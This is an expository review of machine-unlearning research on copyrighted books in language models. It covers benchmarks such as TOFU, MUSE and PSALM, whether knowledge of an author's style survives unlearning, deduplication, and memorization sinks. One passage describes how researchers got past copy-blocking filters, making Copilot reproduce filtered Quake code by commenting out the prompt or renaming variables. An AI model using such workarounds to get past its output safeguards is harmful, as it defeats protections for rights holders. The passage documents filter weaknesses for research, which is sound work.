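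The TOFU benchmark (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) also tests a model's answers to questions. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. The tester trains a model on all of them and then tries to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors. Retraining a model without those authors takes little compute, because the tester only repeats the last stage of training. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

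TOFU has two main scores, model utility and forget quality. Model utility combines the model's results on questions about the remaining authors, real writers and world facts. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the unlearned model and the retrained one, so a score above 0.05 means only that the test found no clear difference. When Maini and colleagues introduced the benchmark, none of the methods they tried unlearned effectively.

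Although TOFU is about authors, it contains none of their books. A model can learn from it where an invented novelist was born, but not how that novelist writes. TOFU therefore measures something like non-literal content and can't measure style.

MUSE is closer to a copyright case. One half uses BBC news articles, and the other uses the Harry Potter books as the forget set and articles from a fan wiki as the retain set. It has six criteria: verbatim recall, knowledge of the text, signs that the text was in the training data, performance on the retain set, how well the method works on larger forget sets, and how well it works over repeated requests. The recall test prompts the model with the start of a passage and compares its continuation with the original using ROUGE-L, which measures how many words the two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps.

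MUSE tests performance on the retain set with questions about the wiki articles. It therefore checks whether a model keeps facts about Harry Potter's world, but not whether it can write a new scene in J. K. Rowling's style. The articles don't contain narrative prose like hers, so training on them probably does little to preserve that style. A separate evaluation, PSALM, does measure style before and after unlearning.

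In 2024, Lee and colleagues found that most of the eight methods they tested reduced both verbatim recall and knowledge of the books, but usually also worsened performance on the retain set. NPO was among the most effective at forgetting, but it also sharply reduced utility.

### Results from 2026

More recent methods have improved this trade-off. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) compared their method, BLADE, with seven others. BLADE trains on the retain set before each forgetting step, and it stops making the model forget a token once the model is uncertain enough about it. It changes only small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

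The table gives some of their results for Llama 2 7B on the Harry Potter half of MUSE. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that needs no copy of the original model. RMU pushes the model's activations on forgotten text toward random values. PDU adjusts the balance between forgetting and retaining during training. All scores run from 0 to 1. The last column combines the other three, treating low scores for the books and high scores for the wiki as good.

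| Model | Knowledge of the books | Overlap with their text | Knowledge of the wiki | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.303 | 0.145 | 0.687 | 0.739 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| NPO | 0.303 | 0.342 | 0.574 | 0.638 |
| SimNPO | 0.238 | 0.002 | 0.600 | 0.753 |
| RMU | 0.210 | 0.113 | 0.598 | 0.738 |
| PDU | 0.139 | 0.129 | 0.372 | 0.600 |
| BLADE | 0.089 | 0.000 | 0.638 | 0.818 |

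BLADE beats the retrained model on the combined score, which gives a model credit for having less knowledge of the books than one that never trained on them. RMU is closest to the retrained model on the three separate measures.

The zeros for text overlap are a bad sign for style. A retrained model scores 0.145 because any normal English continuation of a scene shares words such as "the" and "said" with the real one. To score 0.000, a model has to share almost no words with the original, so BLADE's output after these prompts was probably empty or nonsense. A loss that makes the model uncertain about every token is likely to cause this. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also had Anthropic's Claude judge the quality of the answers, but only for the retain set, so their evaluation didn't penalize a model that could no longer continue a page of fiction.

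TOFU shows the same problem. A Llama 3.2 1B model retrained without 10 percent of the authors still scored 0.379 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.039 for BLADE. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that retrained models often answer correctly about authors they never trained on, probably because the invented profiles resemble each other. A score far below the retrained model's can therefore mean that the answers no longer make sense. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) gives this explanation for the low scores of earlier methods.

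The size of the forget set also affects the trade-off. On TOFU, NPO's utility score was 0.596 when the forget set was 1 percent of the authors, about the same as the retrained model's, but it fell to 0.454 at 5 percent and 0.393 at 10 percent. BLADE and PDU stayed close to 0.59 at all three sizes. PDU had the best combined score on the news half of MUSE, but it collapsed there both when the forget set was four times as large and after two removals in a row. BLADE remained stable in both cases.

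The retrained model and every method that hadn't already collapsed on the books scored lower on the news articles than on the books. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues think this is partly because the news articles to forget and those to keep are so alike. On a measure of shared vocabulary, where 1 means identical, the two sets of news articles score 0.957, compared with 0.391 for the Harry Potter books and the wiki. Their explanation is untested, but it matters for keeping knowledge of an author's style. Removing *Bleak House* while keeping Dickens's other novels would be more like the news task, so the Harry Potter results may be too optimistic a guide.

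### Why a low overlap score proves little

A model can pass a test for copied text without having unlearned any of it. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, showed this with a filter called MemFree, which checks each token before the model outputs it. If the token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data, the program picks a different one, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

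They applied the filter to GPT-Neo, listing every ten-token sequence that occurred at least ten times in the training data. The model could no longer copy any of those sequences, and its output became less similar to the originals overall. But with ordinary prompts, it sometimes got around the filter by writing "&" for "and", misspelling a word or changing the punctuation, and continued the passage. A test for exact ten-token matches would miss these copies, even though a reader would recognize them.

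Ippolito and colleagues also tried prompts that changed the style of the text, though on other systems. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had its own filter for public code that stopped it from completing a famous function from the game *Quake*. When the researchers put a comment mark before each line of the prompt, Copilot wrote out the whole function as comments. When they translated the variable names into French, it completed the function with French names. They also gave GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, neither of which had a filter, the first 100 words of well-known texts in lower case, in capitals or with double spaces. Both models often continued the text from memory in altered form, which a filter for exact matches could have missed.

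"Style" here means only formatting and naming. Still, the models changed these while reciting a text, so what they had memorized wasn't tied to one exact string of characters. An unlearning method that makes only that string unlikely could leave the rest of the memory in place.

*ShadowBench* (2026) found something similar for facts. It tests whether a model that has unlearned a person, such as Elon Musk, can still answer questions that depend on knowing about them. After unlearning, a Qwen reasoning model did very badly on direct questions, with perplexity as high as 2,531. But it still answered 58 to 69 percent of the indirect questions correctly and named the person in its written reasoning more than 89 percent of the time. Its overlap scores collapsed almost as soon as unlearning began, but the name disappeared from its reasoning only when the model broke down.

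*The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether unlearning a novel also removes content derived from it. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 12 fantasy novels and their fan fiction, then used NPO to unlearn one novel that had come out after the model's original training. They measured forgetting by using token probabilities to estimate whether a text was in the training data. By this measure, the model seemed to have forgotten fan-fiction sentences less the more they differed from the novel. The model had also trained on the fan fiction, which weakens this evidence, because a model retrained without the novel would still know those sentences.

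Their main experiment avoids this problem. They generated new sentences that became more likely when a model trained on the forget set, but kept only those whose internal representations were far from those of the original text. They checked whether seven measures of forgetting gave similar results for the new sentences and the forget set. Six of the measures use probabilities, and one counts matching tokens. Across three models, two unlearning methods and three forget sets, the results differed by more than half a standard deviation in 61.1 percent of cases. For the novel, this happened in 38 of 42 cases, and in all 38 the model appeared to have forgotten the new sentences less than the forget set.

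Jia and colleagues chose sentences that were likely to expose a difference, so the percentages don't measure how often the measures fail on ordinary text. They also had no retrained model for comparison, and some of the new sentences may have been easy to predict without the novel. But the results show that a low score on a book's own sentences is weak evidence about what else the model learned from it.

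Jia and colleagues treat this as a failure, because they think people who ask for a book's removal may also expect its plot and style to go. A developer who wants to keep the style would want some of this knowledge to survive. The experiment doesn't show whether knowledge of the style survived, since a sentence may stay likely because of its subject, its style or just its good English.

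## Style measured before and after unlearning

Scharrenberg and Sun appear to be the only researchers who have scored both copied wording and style in the same language model before and after unlearning a text. Their June 2026 evaluation, PSALM, uses one language model to rate how closely another model's output resembles a source passage. Style scores fell nearly as far as scores for copied wording. This could mean that the abilities to recite a text and to imitate its style are entangled, but their way of measuring style would have produced a large fall even if the abilities were separate.

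### The PSALM experiment

Scharrenberg and Sun chose about three works by each of eleven Dutch authors from before 1900 and used language models to translate excerpts into English and modern Dutch. For each excerpt of roughly 200 to 800 tokens, a language model also wrote a request for a scene "in the style of" the author or the work, mentioning characters, settings or events from the excerpt. This produced about 500 pairs of requests and excerpts.

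They then fine-tuned separate English and Dutch versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to answer each request with the matching excerpt. Finally, they used NPO with a retain term to make each version forget roughly 130 of the pairs and keep the other 350 or so. The forget set contained every book by some authors and only particular books by others.

OpenAI's GPT-5-nano was the judge. It scored writing style by comparing vocabulary, sentence structure, rhythm, rhetorical devices, organization and tone, using five levels: 0 (clearly different), 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 (near-identical). It scored narrative voice separately, based mostly on point of view and the narrator's distance from the characters. It also scored character, plot, scene sequence and world-building.

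Scharrenberg and Sun measured copied wording in three ways. Exact match is the share of outputs that contain the whole excerpt word for word. BLEU measures how many of the output's word sequences, up to four words long, also occur in the excerpt. ROUGE-L is the word-overlap score that MUSE uses. The table gives the averages for the forget set.

| Measure | Original model (English / Dutch) | Fine-tuned (English / Dutch) | Unlearned (both languages) |
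|---|---|---|---|
| Copied wording | 0.05 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.11–0.13 |
| Style and voice | 0.18 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Character, plot, scenes, world | 0.21 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.23–0.31 |

Exact match fell from nearly 1 to 0, so the unlearned models no longer reproduced any of the forgotten excerpts in full. The separate scores for writing style and narrative voice fell from nearly 1 to between about 0.25 and 0.35.

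Unlearning reversed 90 to 94 percent of the rise in copied wording that fine-tuning had caused. For style, the reversal was 84 to 94 percent in English and 74 to 83 percent in Dutch. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that verbatim and stylistic memorization are distinct because copied wording fell further than style. But the difference is small, and there may be none in English.

They also found that some outputs still closely resembled the forgotten excerpts, especially in their characters and world-building. Some of that resemblance probably came from the requests, which named characters and settings from the excerpts. A model that had never seen the book could have used those details too.

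### Exact match and the retained passages

The 350 retained pairs might be better evidence that a model can keep a style even when it recites less text exactly. In English, exact match fell from 1.00 to 0.55, while the writing style score fell only from 0.99 to 0.82.

| Retain set | English before | English after | Dutch before | Dutch after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
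| BLEU | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| ROUGE-L | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Writing style | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Narrative voice | 0.99 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Plot | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

Most of the gap arises because a single changed word breaks an exact match. A reader would hardly notice one wrong token in every 840, but a model with that average error rate will copy only about 55 percent of 500-token excerpts exactly.

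BLEU and ROUGE-L are fairer comparisons for the writing-style score because they also give partial credit. In English, BLEU fell by 0.23, ROUGE-L by 0.19 and the writing-style score by 0.17. In Dutch, ROUGE-L and the writing-style score both fell by 0.12.

The averages also allow a rough estimate of the scores for excerpts that the models no longer copied exactly. If every exact copy scored 1 on all measures, the other 45 percent of English outputs averaged about 0.49 on BLEU, 0.58 on ROUGE-L and 0.60 on writing style. The other Dutch outputs averaged 0.71 on BLEU and 0.69 on writing style. Style scores seem to have followed the amount of copied text quite closely.

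In Dutch, only the three overlap measures fell by a statistically significant amount on the retain set. But the writing style score fell by as much as ROUGE-L, so this doesn't show that style was more durable. The judge's five-level scores probably varied more between excerpts, which makes a fall of the same size harder to detect.

### Style judged against the requested passage

The judge compared each output with the excerpt the request was meant to produce. An exact copy has the same style as the original, so a model that recites will score about 1 for style whether or not it can write anything new in that style. Nearly all the outputs of the fine-tuned models were exact copies, so their style scores mostly measured recitation again and had to fall when recitation stopped.

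After unlearning, by contrast, a model could write a convincing new scene in an author's style and still score poorly because the scene differs from one particular excerpt. *Bleak House*, for example, alternates between an unnamed narrator in the present tense and Esther Summerson, who tells her own story in the past tense. A judge comparing a chapter by each narrator would have to give them a low score for narrative voice, although Dickens wrote both. Scharrenberg and Sun didn't score pairs of different passages by the same author, so it is unclear whether 0.3 is a poor score for an imitation or close to the best a new scene could get.

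Content can also affect a style score. The judge had instructions to ignore meaning when it compared vocabulary, but two accounts of the same shipwreck will share many words and probably much of their pace. Scharrenberg and Sun tested the judge on 50 pairs of passages they had constructed, scoring each pair five times. It came within 0.2 of the intended score in 237 of 250 trials. But the pairs meant to score 1 were nearly identical texts, with changes such as different character names, so the test didn't show whether the judge would recognize one style in two passages with unrelated content. The researchers also didn't compare its scores with those of human readers.

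Translation makes style even harder to isolate. The same one or two language models translated all eleven authors' work and may have given it a common style. A model trained on the retained excerpts would keep that style after forgetting the other excerpts, which could explain part of the remaining resemblance.

PSALM includes one score that comes closer to measuring style on new content. Its pastiche evaluator gives credit for recognizable imitation with substantially different characters and plot. Pastiche scores were low throughout and rose slightly after unlearning, mainly in English and on the retain set. A model that stopped copying and kept some of the style would produce this pattern. But the rise is weak evidence because it is small, the pastiche evaluator was one of the two with the largest errors in the validation tests, and its score also depends on whether the text reads as a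 tribute.

Low style scores can also come from writing that is poor in general. Scharrenberg and Sun didn't report fluency or general ability after unlearning, and NPO can damage both. If some outputs were repetitive or incoherent, the judge would have given them low style scores even if the model had no more trouble with that author's style than with any other.

### The missing comparisons

Scharrenberg and Sun compared the unlearned models with the original Llama, which had not been fine-tuned on any of the excerpts. The proper baseline is a model fine-tuned on the retain set alone. That model would have learned from hundreds of excerpts of old Dutch literature, including other books by some of the authors whose excerpts were unlearned, and would presumably score above the original. It could show the same resemblance that remains in the unlearned models.

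Even the comparison with the original models is uncertain. Scharrenberg and Sun write in their methods section that the original models received more abstract requests, based on themes in the books, but in an appendix they describe the requests as identical. If the original models didn't receive the names and events, that alone lowered their scores.

Scharrenberg and Sun ran a statistical test to check whether unlearning had returned the models to their original level. They treated differences of less than 0.1 as unimportant and concluded that none of the unlearned models had returned to that level. But the printed results can't support this conclusion, because the table compares the unlearned models with the fine-tuned ones and covers only the retain set. The appendix labels the same fine-tuned averages "baseline". On the forget set, the unlearned models' English style scores were only 0.05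 to 0.13 above the original model's, so the test might have found them equivalent.

The most useful comparison would have been between authors who still had books in the retain set and authors who had none, for whom some loss of style was correct. If style scores fell less for the authors with retained books, those books had probably protected the style. This difference would be informative even though both groups would have the same problem with content. Scharrenberg and Sun recorded the author of every output but don't separate the two groups in the main results or the appendix. They published their code, training corpus and models, so someone else could make the comparison.

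### Tests of characters and plot

Other researchers have looked beyond exact wording, but they mostly measure non-literal content. In *CopyBench* (2024), Chen, Asai and colleagues tested whether models copy events and characters from 118 copyrighted novels. They gave a model an opening based on an event in one of the novels and asked it for an original story. One program checked the story against a list of about 20 events from the novel, and another looked for character names that weren't in the prompt. A story counted as copying if it passed a threshold of five events or three characters. The programs' results matched human judgments fairly well on events and very well on characters.

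To measure literal copying, they gave a model 200 words from a novel and counted how often it reproduced the next 50 almost exactly. The results for Llama 3 70B show how far wording and content can come apart:

| Model | Literal copying | Event copying | Character copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| With the MemFree filter | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| Instruct version | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

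MemFree, the filter that Ippolito and colleagues had shown to be easy to evade, blocked copied wording but not copied characters and events. It doesn't change the model's weights, so this result doesn't show how the model stores wording, characters or events. The model's instruct version has different weights and copied less of all three, but its score for recalling facts from the books also fell, from 40.0 to 30.2. Further training didn't always reduce both kinds of copying, since the instruct version of Mixtral copied less text than the base model but copied events more often (2.0 percent, up from 1.3).

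CopyBench doesn't score style. It would count a story about Harry and Hermione as copying even if the prose were nothing like J. K. Rowling's, and it wouldn't count a perfect imitation of her prose with new characters. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which describes a way to reduce copying while a model generates text, includes results on CopyBench's non-literal test but leaves a more thorough evaluation to future work.

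In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on five classic novels, including *Dracula* and *Pride and Prejudice*, until it had memorized much of the text. They then applied direct preference optimization, the paired-answer technique that NPO adapts. The average share of a passage that the model copied in long runs fell from 26.3 to 0.2 percent. An automatic test flagged 10 of 200 answers to plot questions as too close to the book before this training, and 11 of 200 after it.

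The model had also become much worse at writing, which complicates what looks like a clean separation of wording from content. It produced repetitive text in 58 percent of its answers to factual questions, up from 8 percent. On questions about the plot, human raters scored its coherence at 2.0 out of 5, down from 3.5. Raters also found a larger change in content than the automatic test measured. They flagged 48 percent of a sample of answers before the training and 32 percent after it.

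The results for Mistral 7B are easier to interpret because it didn't become more repetitive. Its copied share fell from 14.1 to 5.5 percent, and the number of flagged answers went from 23 to 22. Alshehyari and colleagues attribute the lack of change in content to training pairs that targeted only verbatim copying. But a quarter of their 800 pairs taught the model to prefer a refusal over a close retelling of the plot, so content may have been harder to remove than wording. Like CopyBench, the study didn't measure style.

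### A direct test

To find out whether unlearning preserves knowledge of style, researchers would have to ask the unlearned model for new scenes in the author's style and have them judged blind alongside scenes from a retrained model. At the scale of PSALM, this would take little compute. Scharrenberg and Sun estimate that their whole project took about 30 GPU hours, including four for fine-tuning.

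The researchers could train an open model on several books by each of five authors whose work was rare in its original training data. Famous authors would be a poor choice because the model would already have learned their styles. One copy of the trained model would then unlearn a single book. The retrained model would start from the same open model and go through the same training without that book. In a second round, the researchers could remove everything by one author and retrain another model without those books to show how much of the author's style should be lost.

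Every model would write the same scenes in the style of each of the five authors, on subjects that none of the authors had written about, such as a broken lift in an office block. Because the subjects would be the same for every author, they couldn't reveal whose style a model was imitating. The researchers would remove names and catchphrases, and discard any scene that shared a long run of words with the author's books, so that a model couldn't get a high style score by reciting those books.

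Human judges would read a few passages by each author and decide whose style each new scene most resembled, without knowing which model had written it. These passages should come from books that none of the models had trained on. A classifier could label more scenes, but its labels would need to be checked against the human judges' decisions.

To allow for accidental matches, the models would also write the scenes with no author named. If $s$ is the share of scenes that the judges match to the right author, the amount of style the unlearned model has kept is

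$$K=\frac{s_{\text{unlearned}}-s_{\text{no author}}}{s_{\text{retrained}}-s_{\text{no author}}}.$$

Suppose the judges match 20 percent of the scenes written with no author named, 60 percent of those from the retrained model and 56 percent of those from the unlearned model. Then $K$ is (56 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 90 percent. A value well above 100 percent would also depart from the standard.

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) scores unlearning in a similar way. On Harry Potter text and BBC news, it judges success by how closely an unlearned model's output matches that of a model never trained on the text. It compares the outputs using measures of text similarity, but the same principle works for style.

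The researchers would also run prefix tests on obscure passages from the forgotten book, with many altered prompts. If recall fell to the retrained model's level and $K$ stayed near 100 percent, the method would have removed the recitation and kept the style, at least until further training. If $K$ fell sharply, they would need to rule out general damage, which they could do by having another copy of the model unlearn a book by a different author. If that copy became equally bad at imitating the first author, the loss would have had little to do with the connection between the first author's text and style.

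Invented texts would give even tighter control. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) spreads profiles of 120 imaginary professors across five documents, each in a different format, such as an interview or a career timeline. Sixty profiles appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 of its own. The test is to unlearn the timeline document while keeping the facts it shares with the other four, with a retrained model for comparison. Most of the nine methods tested removed the wording but had trouble removing the facts found only in that document without damaging the shared ones.

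Jeung and colleagues didn't ask the unlearned models to write a new timeline, which would have tested whether the format survived. But that format appeared only in the forget set, so a model that lost it would be behaving correctly. A test of whether style can survive unlearning needs the same style in both the forget set and the retain set. *FictionalQA* would suit such a test better because it describes each set of invented facts in several kinds of document, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. A researcher could remove the news articles about some events, keep those about others, and then ask the model for a news article about something new. Genre styles like these would be easier to learn than an individual author's style, and probably easier to keep.

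Any of these tests would need more scenes than there were excerpts to forget in PSALM. Researchers would need nearly 400 scenes from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in correct matches from 60 to 50 percent. With 130 scenes from each, the smallest fall they could detect that reliably would be about 17 percentage points.

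## Preventing memorization during training: deduplication and dedicated neurons

All the removal methods so far start from a model that has already memorized the text. Before training, a developer can instead try to prevent the problem by removing repeated copies from the data or by making memorized passages collect in neurons that are easy to delete afterwards. The researchers who tested these ideas measured copying and general prediction quality but not style directly, although one experiment with children's stories comes fairly close.

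### Why repetition leads to recitation

After a model trains on a passage, later training on other texts partly reverses what it learned. Eichin and colleagues found that this interference makes Pythia models forget repeated passages. They think this is why a passage must be repeated so many times before a model can recite it.

Language models recite a passage far more often when the training data contains many copies of it. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. A sequence that occurred ten times in the training data was generated about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. If this followed a simple power law, recitation would grow with the cube of the number of copies, so removing half the copies would cut it to an eighth. This is probably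 partly because small gains in the probability of each token compound over a passage.

Style doesn't depend on copies in this way. A model encounters Dickens's parallel clauses in many different passages, and a second copy of one passage adds little to what the first copy taught. Suppose 1,000 websites quote the fog paragraph from *Bleak House*. Deleting 999 of the quotations removes most of the pressure to memorize the wording, but the model still trains on the paragraph once, along with the rest of the novel and Dickens's other books. We should therefore expect deduplication to reduce recall much more than it harms style. (It isn't unlearning, because one copy stays in the training data.)

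### The first deduplication studies

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a great deal of repetition in standard training sets. In C4, a large collection of web pages, one 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared more than 60,000 times.

Researchers tried two ways of removing copies. The first deletes the extra copies of any string of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once. It finds these strings by sorting every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, which puts repeated strings next to each other. The second compares whole documents by their five-token sequences and removes near-copies, defined as documents that differ by less than about a fifth of their length.

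The researchers then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on each cleaned version, and generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt. The table shows the share of generated tokens that belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data.

| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-copies of documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
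| Repeated strings removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication reduced copying about tenfold. Perplexity was generally no worse, and in some cases it was up to 10 percent lower. Kandpal and colleagues tested two of the same models with longer copied passages and found that copying fell about twentyfold.

Models trained on deduplicated data still copied more after a second pass through it, because a second pass repeats every text. They also copied text that had many duplicates in the original data more often than text that had none. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests that this is because any deduplication method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some copies. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro pruned Pythia models that had trained on deduplicated data, and each model had still memorized enough sequences for them to sample 20,000.

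The perplexity results show that deduplication did no general harm, but they come from web pages, news and Wikipedia, so they are weak evidence about any one novelist's style. Lee and colleagues also say they didn't investigate the negative consequences of deduplication.

Deduplication may protect larger models less. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, report that larger models need fewer repetitions to memorize a sequence, even when the data are random strings of zeros and ones. They also found that a model trained to memorize many random sequences memorizes new ones faster. If this holds for ordinary text, a large model could memorize a passage from a few copies that deduplication missed, even when a small model would not.

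A developer could instead train a model, delete the examples it memorized from the training data, and train again. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes this for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's predictions. The smaller model had memorized 706 examples. After the researchers removed those examples and trained it again, it memorized only four, all of them new. Because this method removes the texts completely, the model would lose more knowledge of style than it would with deduplication if most of the memorized examples came from one author.

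### Copies that are almost the same

Exact-match deduplication assumes that slightly different copies do little harm. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) tested this assumption by adding invented 100-token passages to the training data of four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Each passage appeared once in its original form and several times in altered forms.

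They measured memorization by how reliably a test based on the model's token probabilities could identify passages from the training data. They then calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect as the altered ones. If ten altered copies have the effect of six exact ones, each altered copy counts as 0.6. The table gives some results for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

| Change to each copy | Value in exact copies |
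|---|---|
| A random token inserted between every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Two copies with a tenth of their words changed therefore contribute more to memorization than one exact copy. The researchers got similar results when they measured how closely the model could reproduce the passages.

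Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. A copy with 15 percent of its tokens replaced at random counted as 0.43, more than any of the paraphrases, even though the replacements badly distort its meaning. GPT-4o's paraphrases counted for more than Llama's, but they also kept more of the original word sequences.

This is mildly encouraging for keeping knowledge of style. Another page of Dickens has the same stylistic habits as the fog paragraph but shares very few of its word sequences, so training on that page should add little to the model's recall of the paragraph. A developer could then remove near-copies of a famous page and leave the author's other pages in the data. But Shilov and colleagues didn't test passages that share only a style, and they caution that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

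Near-copies are also common. The researchers searched SlimPajama, a training set already deduplicated at the document level, for variants of 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times. On average, each sequence had about 4,000 more variants within 14 edits and over 20,000 within 50. Removing repeated 50-token strings would still leave about 2,500 variants within 20 edits. These figures are extrapolated from 5 percent of the data, and sequences with 1,000 exact copies are unusual. Many come from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French villages. But *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), an earlier paper on a different training set, found that almost 30 percent of repeated sequences had at least one variant with four or fewer tokens changed.

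Old novels probably have the same problem. If two scans of *Bleak House* differ by one misread word in every 40 tokens, they have no 50-token string in common, and exact matching will keep both. Lowering the threshold to 20 tokens would catch them, but it would also delete long formulas that recur in contracts or prayers and are part of the style of those texts.

### Why natural text is hard to remove

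Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (*Memorization Sinks*, 2025) wanted to train a model on repeated text and still be able to delete the memorized part later. They first tested whether it could be deleted after ordinary training. They trained a 344-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written children's stories, using 100 stories repeated 128 times each and 20,000 stories that appeared once. In a second version, they attached random tokens to the 100 repeated stories, so the model had to memorize text that followed no pattern.

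They then used two methods to find the neurons responsible for memorization. One trains a mask to select them, and the other scores each neuron by its contribution to the output. Switching off the selected neurons made the memorized text harder to predict in both versions, but it damaged the model's predictions of new stories more when the memorized text was natural. The scoring method was very effective at removing random tokens but much less effective on natural stories.

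This agrees with Huang and colleagues, who planted passages in Pythia's training data and found that general language ability contributes to recitation. But the repeated stories made up about 39 percent of everything the model saw in training, far more than any one book would in a real training set. The model must have learned much of its general ability from those 100 stories, which could make that ability unusually hard to separate from its memory of them.

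A theorem in the paper gives a reason to expect entanglement. In simple networks, training tends to find the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose a passage activates ten features equally strongly, one unique to it and nine shared with other text, and producing the right word requires a total weight change of 10. Putting the whole change on the unique feature adds 10², or 100, to the sum. Spreading it evenly over all ten adds only 10 × 1², or 10. Training therefore favours using the shared features, even though a solution that uses only the unique feature exists and would be easier to remove.

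The proof covers a two-layer linear network under strong assumptions. It shows that training won't reach the completely separate solution, but it does not estimate how much a real model stores in shared weights.

### Forcing repeated text into reserved neurons

An obvious remedy is to reserve some neurons for repeated text. Ghosal and colleagues tried this with a version of gradient routing, a technique Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024. During training, the repeated stories could change only the weights of the reserved neurons, and all other stories could change only the weights of the general neurons. Deleting the reserved neurons should then have removed the memorized stories and nothing else.

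Even before any deletion, the model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model did, because the rule had kept its general neurons from learning anything from the repeated stories. Those stories contain the same grammar and storytelling conventions as the others, so the general neurons missed useful information about style as well as the exact wording.

Deletion then made the model even worse, and the damage grew as training went on. The reserved neurons had stayed active while the model trained on other stories, and the general neurons had adapted to them. For example, if a word needs a score of 5 and the reserved neurons contribute 2, the general neurons learn to contribute 3. Deleting the reserved neurons then leaves a score of only 3. Controlling which neurons a text can change is therefore not enough, because the general neurons also have to learn to work without the reserved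 ones.

### Memorization sinks

The researchers let every text train the general neurons but also gave each text a fixed set of additional neurons, called memorization sinks. In the 344-million-parameter model, all texts shared 70 percent of the neurons in each MLP block, and the other 30 percent formed the pool of sinks. Each text's identification number determined which 30 percent of the pool was active, or about 370 of the block's 4,096 neurons. The same sinks were therefore active each time the model trained on that text. After training, the researchers deleted the whole pool.

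There are far fewer sinks than texts, so each text has its own combination of sinks but shares the individual neurons with others. The method works because other texts interfere with the sinks less often. A simplified version of the researchers' analysis gives the amount of passage-specific memory in a neuron as

$$m=a\,k-b\,p\,(N-k),$$

where the passage appears $k$ times in $N$ training steps. Each appearance adds $a$, each other text that uses the neuron erases $b$, and $p$ is the share of other texts that use it. Suppose a passage appears 10 times in 1,000 steps, with $a=1$ and $b=0.01$. A shared neuron, for which $p=1$, ends up with 10 − 9.9, or 0.1. A sink with $p=0.3$ keeps 10 − 2.97, or about 7. What many texts have in common, by contrast, builds up in the shared neurons because each text reinforces it.

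Switching the sinks on and off also prevents the shared neurons from depending on any particular sink, because each sink is inactive for most texts.

In the small experiment, the model with its sinks removed predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same data, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. Removing the sinks raised its loss on the repeated stories from nearly zero to about two-thirds of the loss of a model that hadn't memorized them.

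Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens. Most of the text came from SlimPajama, with 5,000 repeated TinyStories documents mixed in. After ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones. Training with sinks and then deleting them closed at least half of this gap. Loss on new stories was about the same as after ordinary training and, in the smaller model, clearly lower than after training on each of the 5,000 stories only once.

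This is the closest these studies come to measuring style. TinyStories made up only a small part of the training data and has a distinctive style, with a small vocabulary, short sentences and predictable plots. A model that predicts new stories in this genre well must have learned many of these features, and it kept them when the researchers deleted the sinks. But predicting a story isn't the same as writing one, and this is the style of a genre rather than of an individual author. The result also shows a possible drawback of deduplication, since the model had learned something useful about a rare genre from the extra copies.

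### What stays memorized

With up to half of the gap remaining, the model still predicts the repeated stories better than new ones, but it may be unable to recite them. Suppose the loss per token is 1.0 on new stories and 0.005 on memorized ones. The model then has a 78 percent chance of reproducing a typical 50-token passage from a memorized story. If half the gap closes, the loss rises to about 0.5 and the chance falls to about one in 80 billion. But the average loss can be this high even if the model can still recite a few stories. The researchers report losses, not prefix tests, and leave attempts to extract the text with adversarial prompts to future work.

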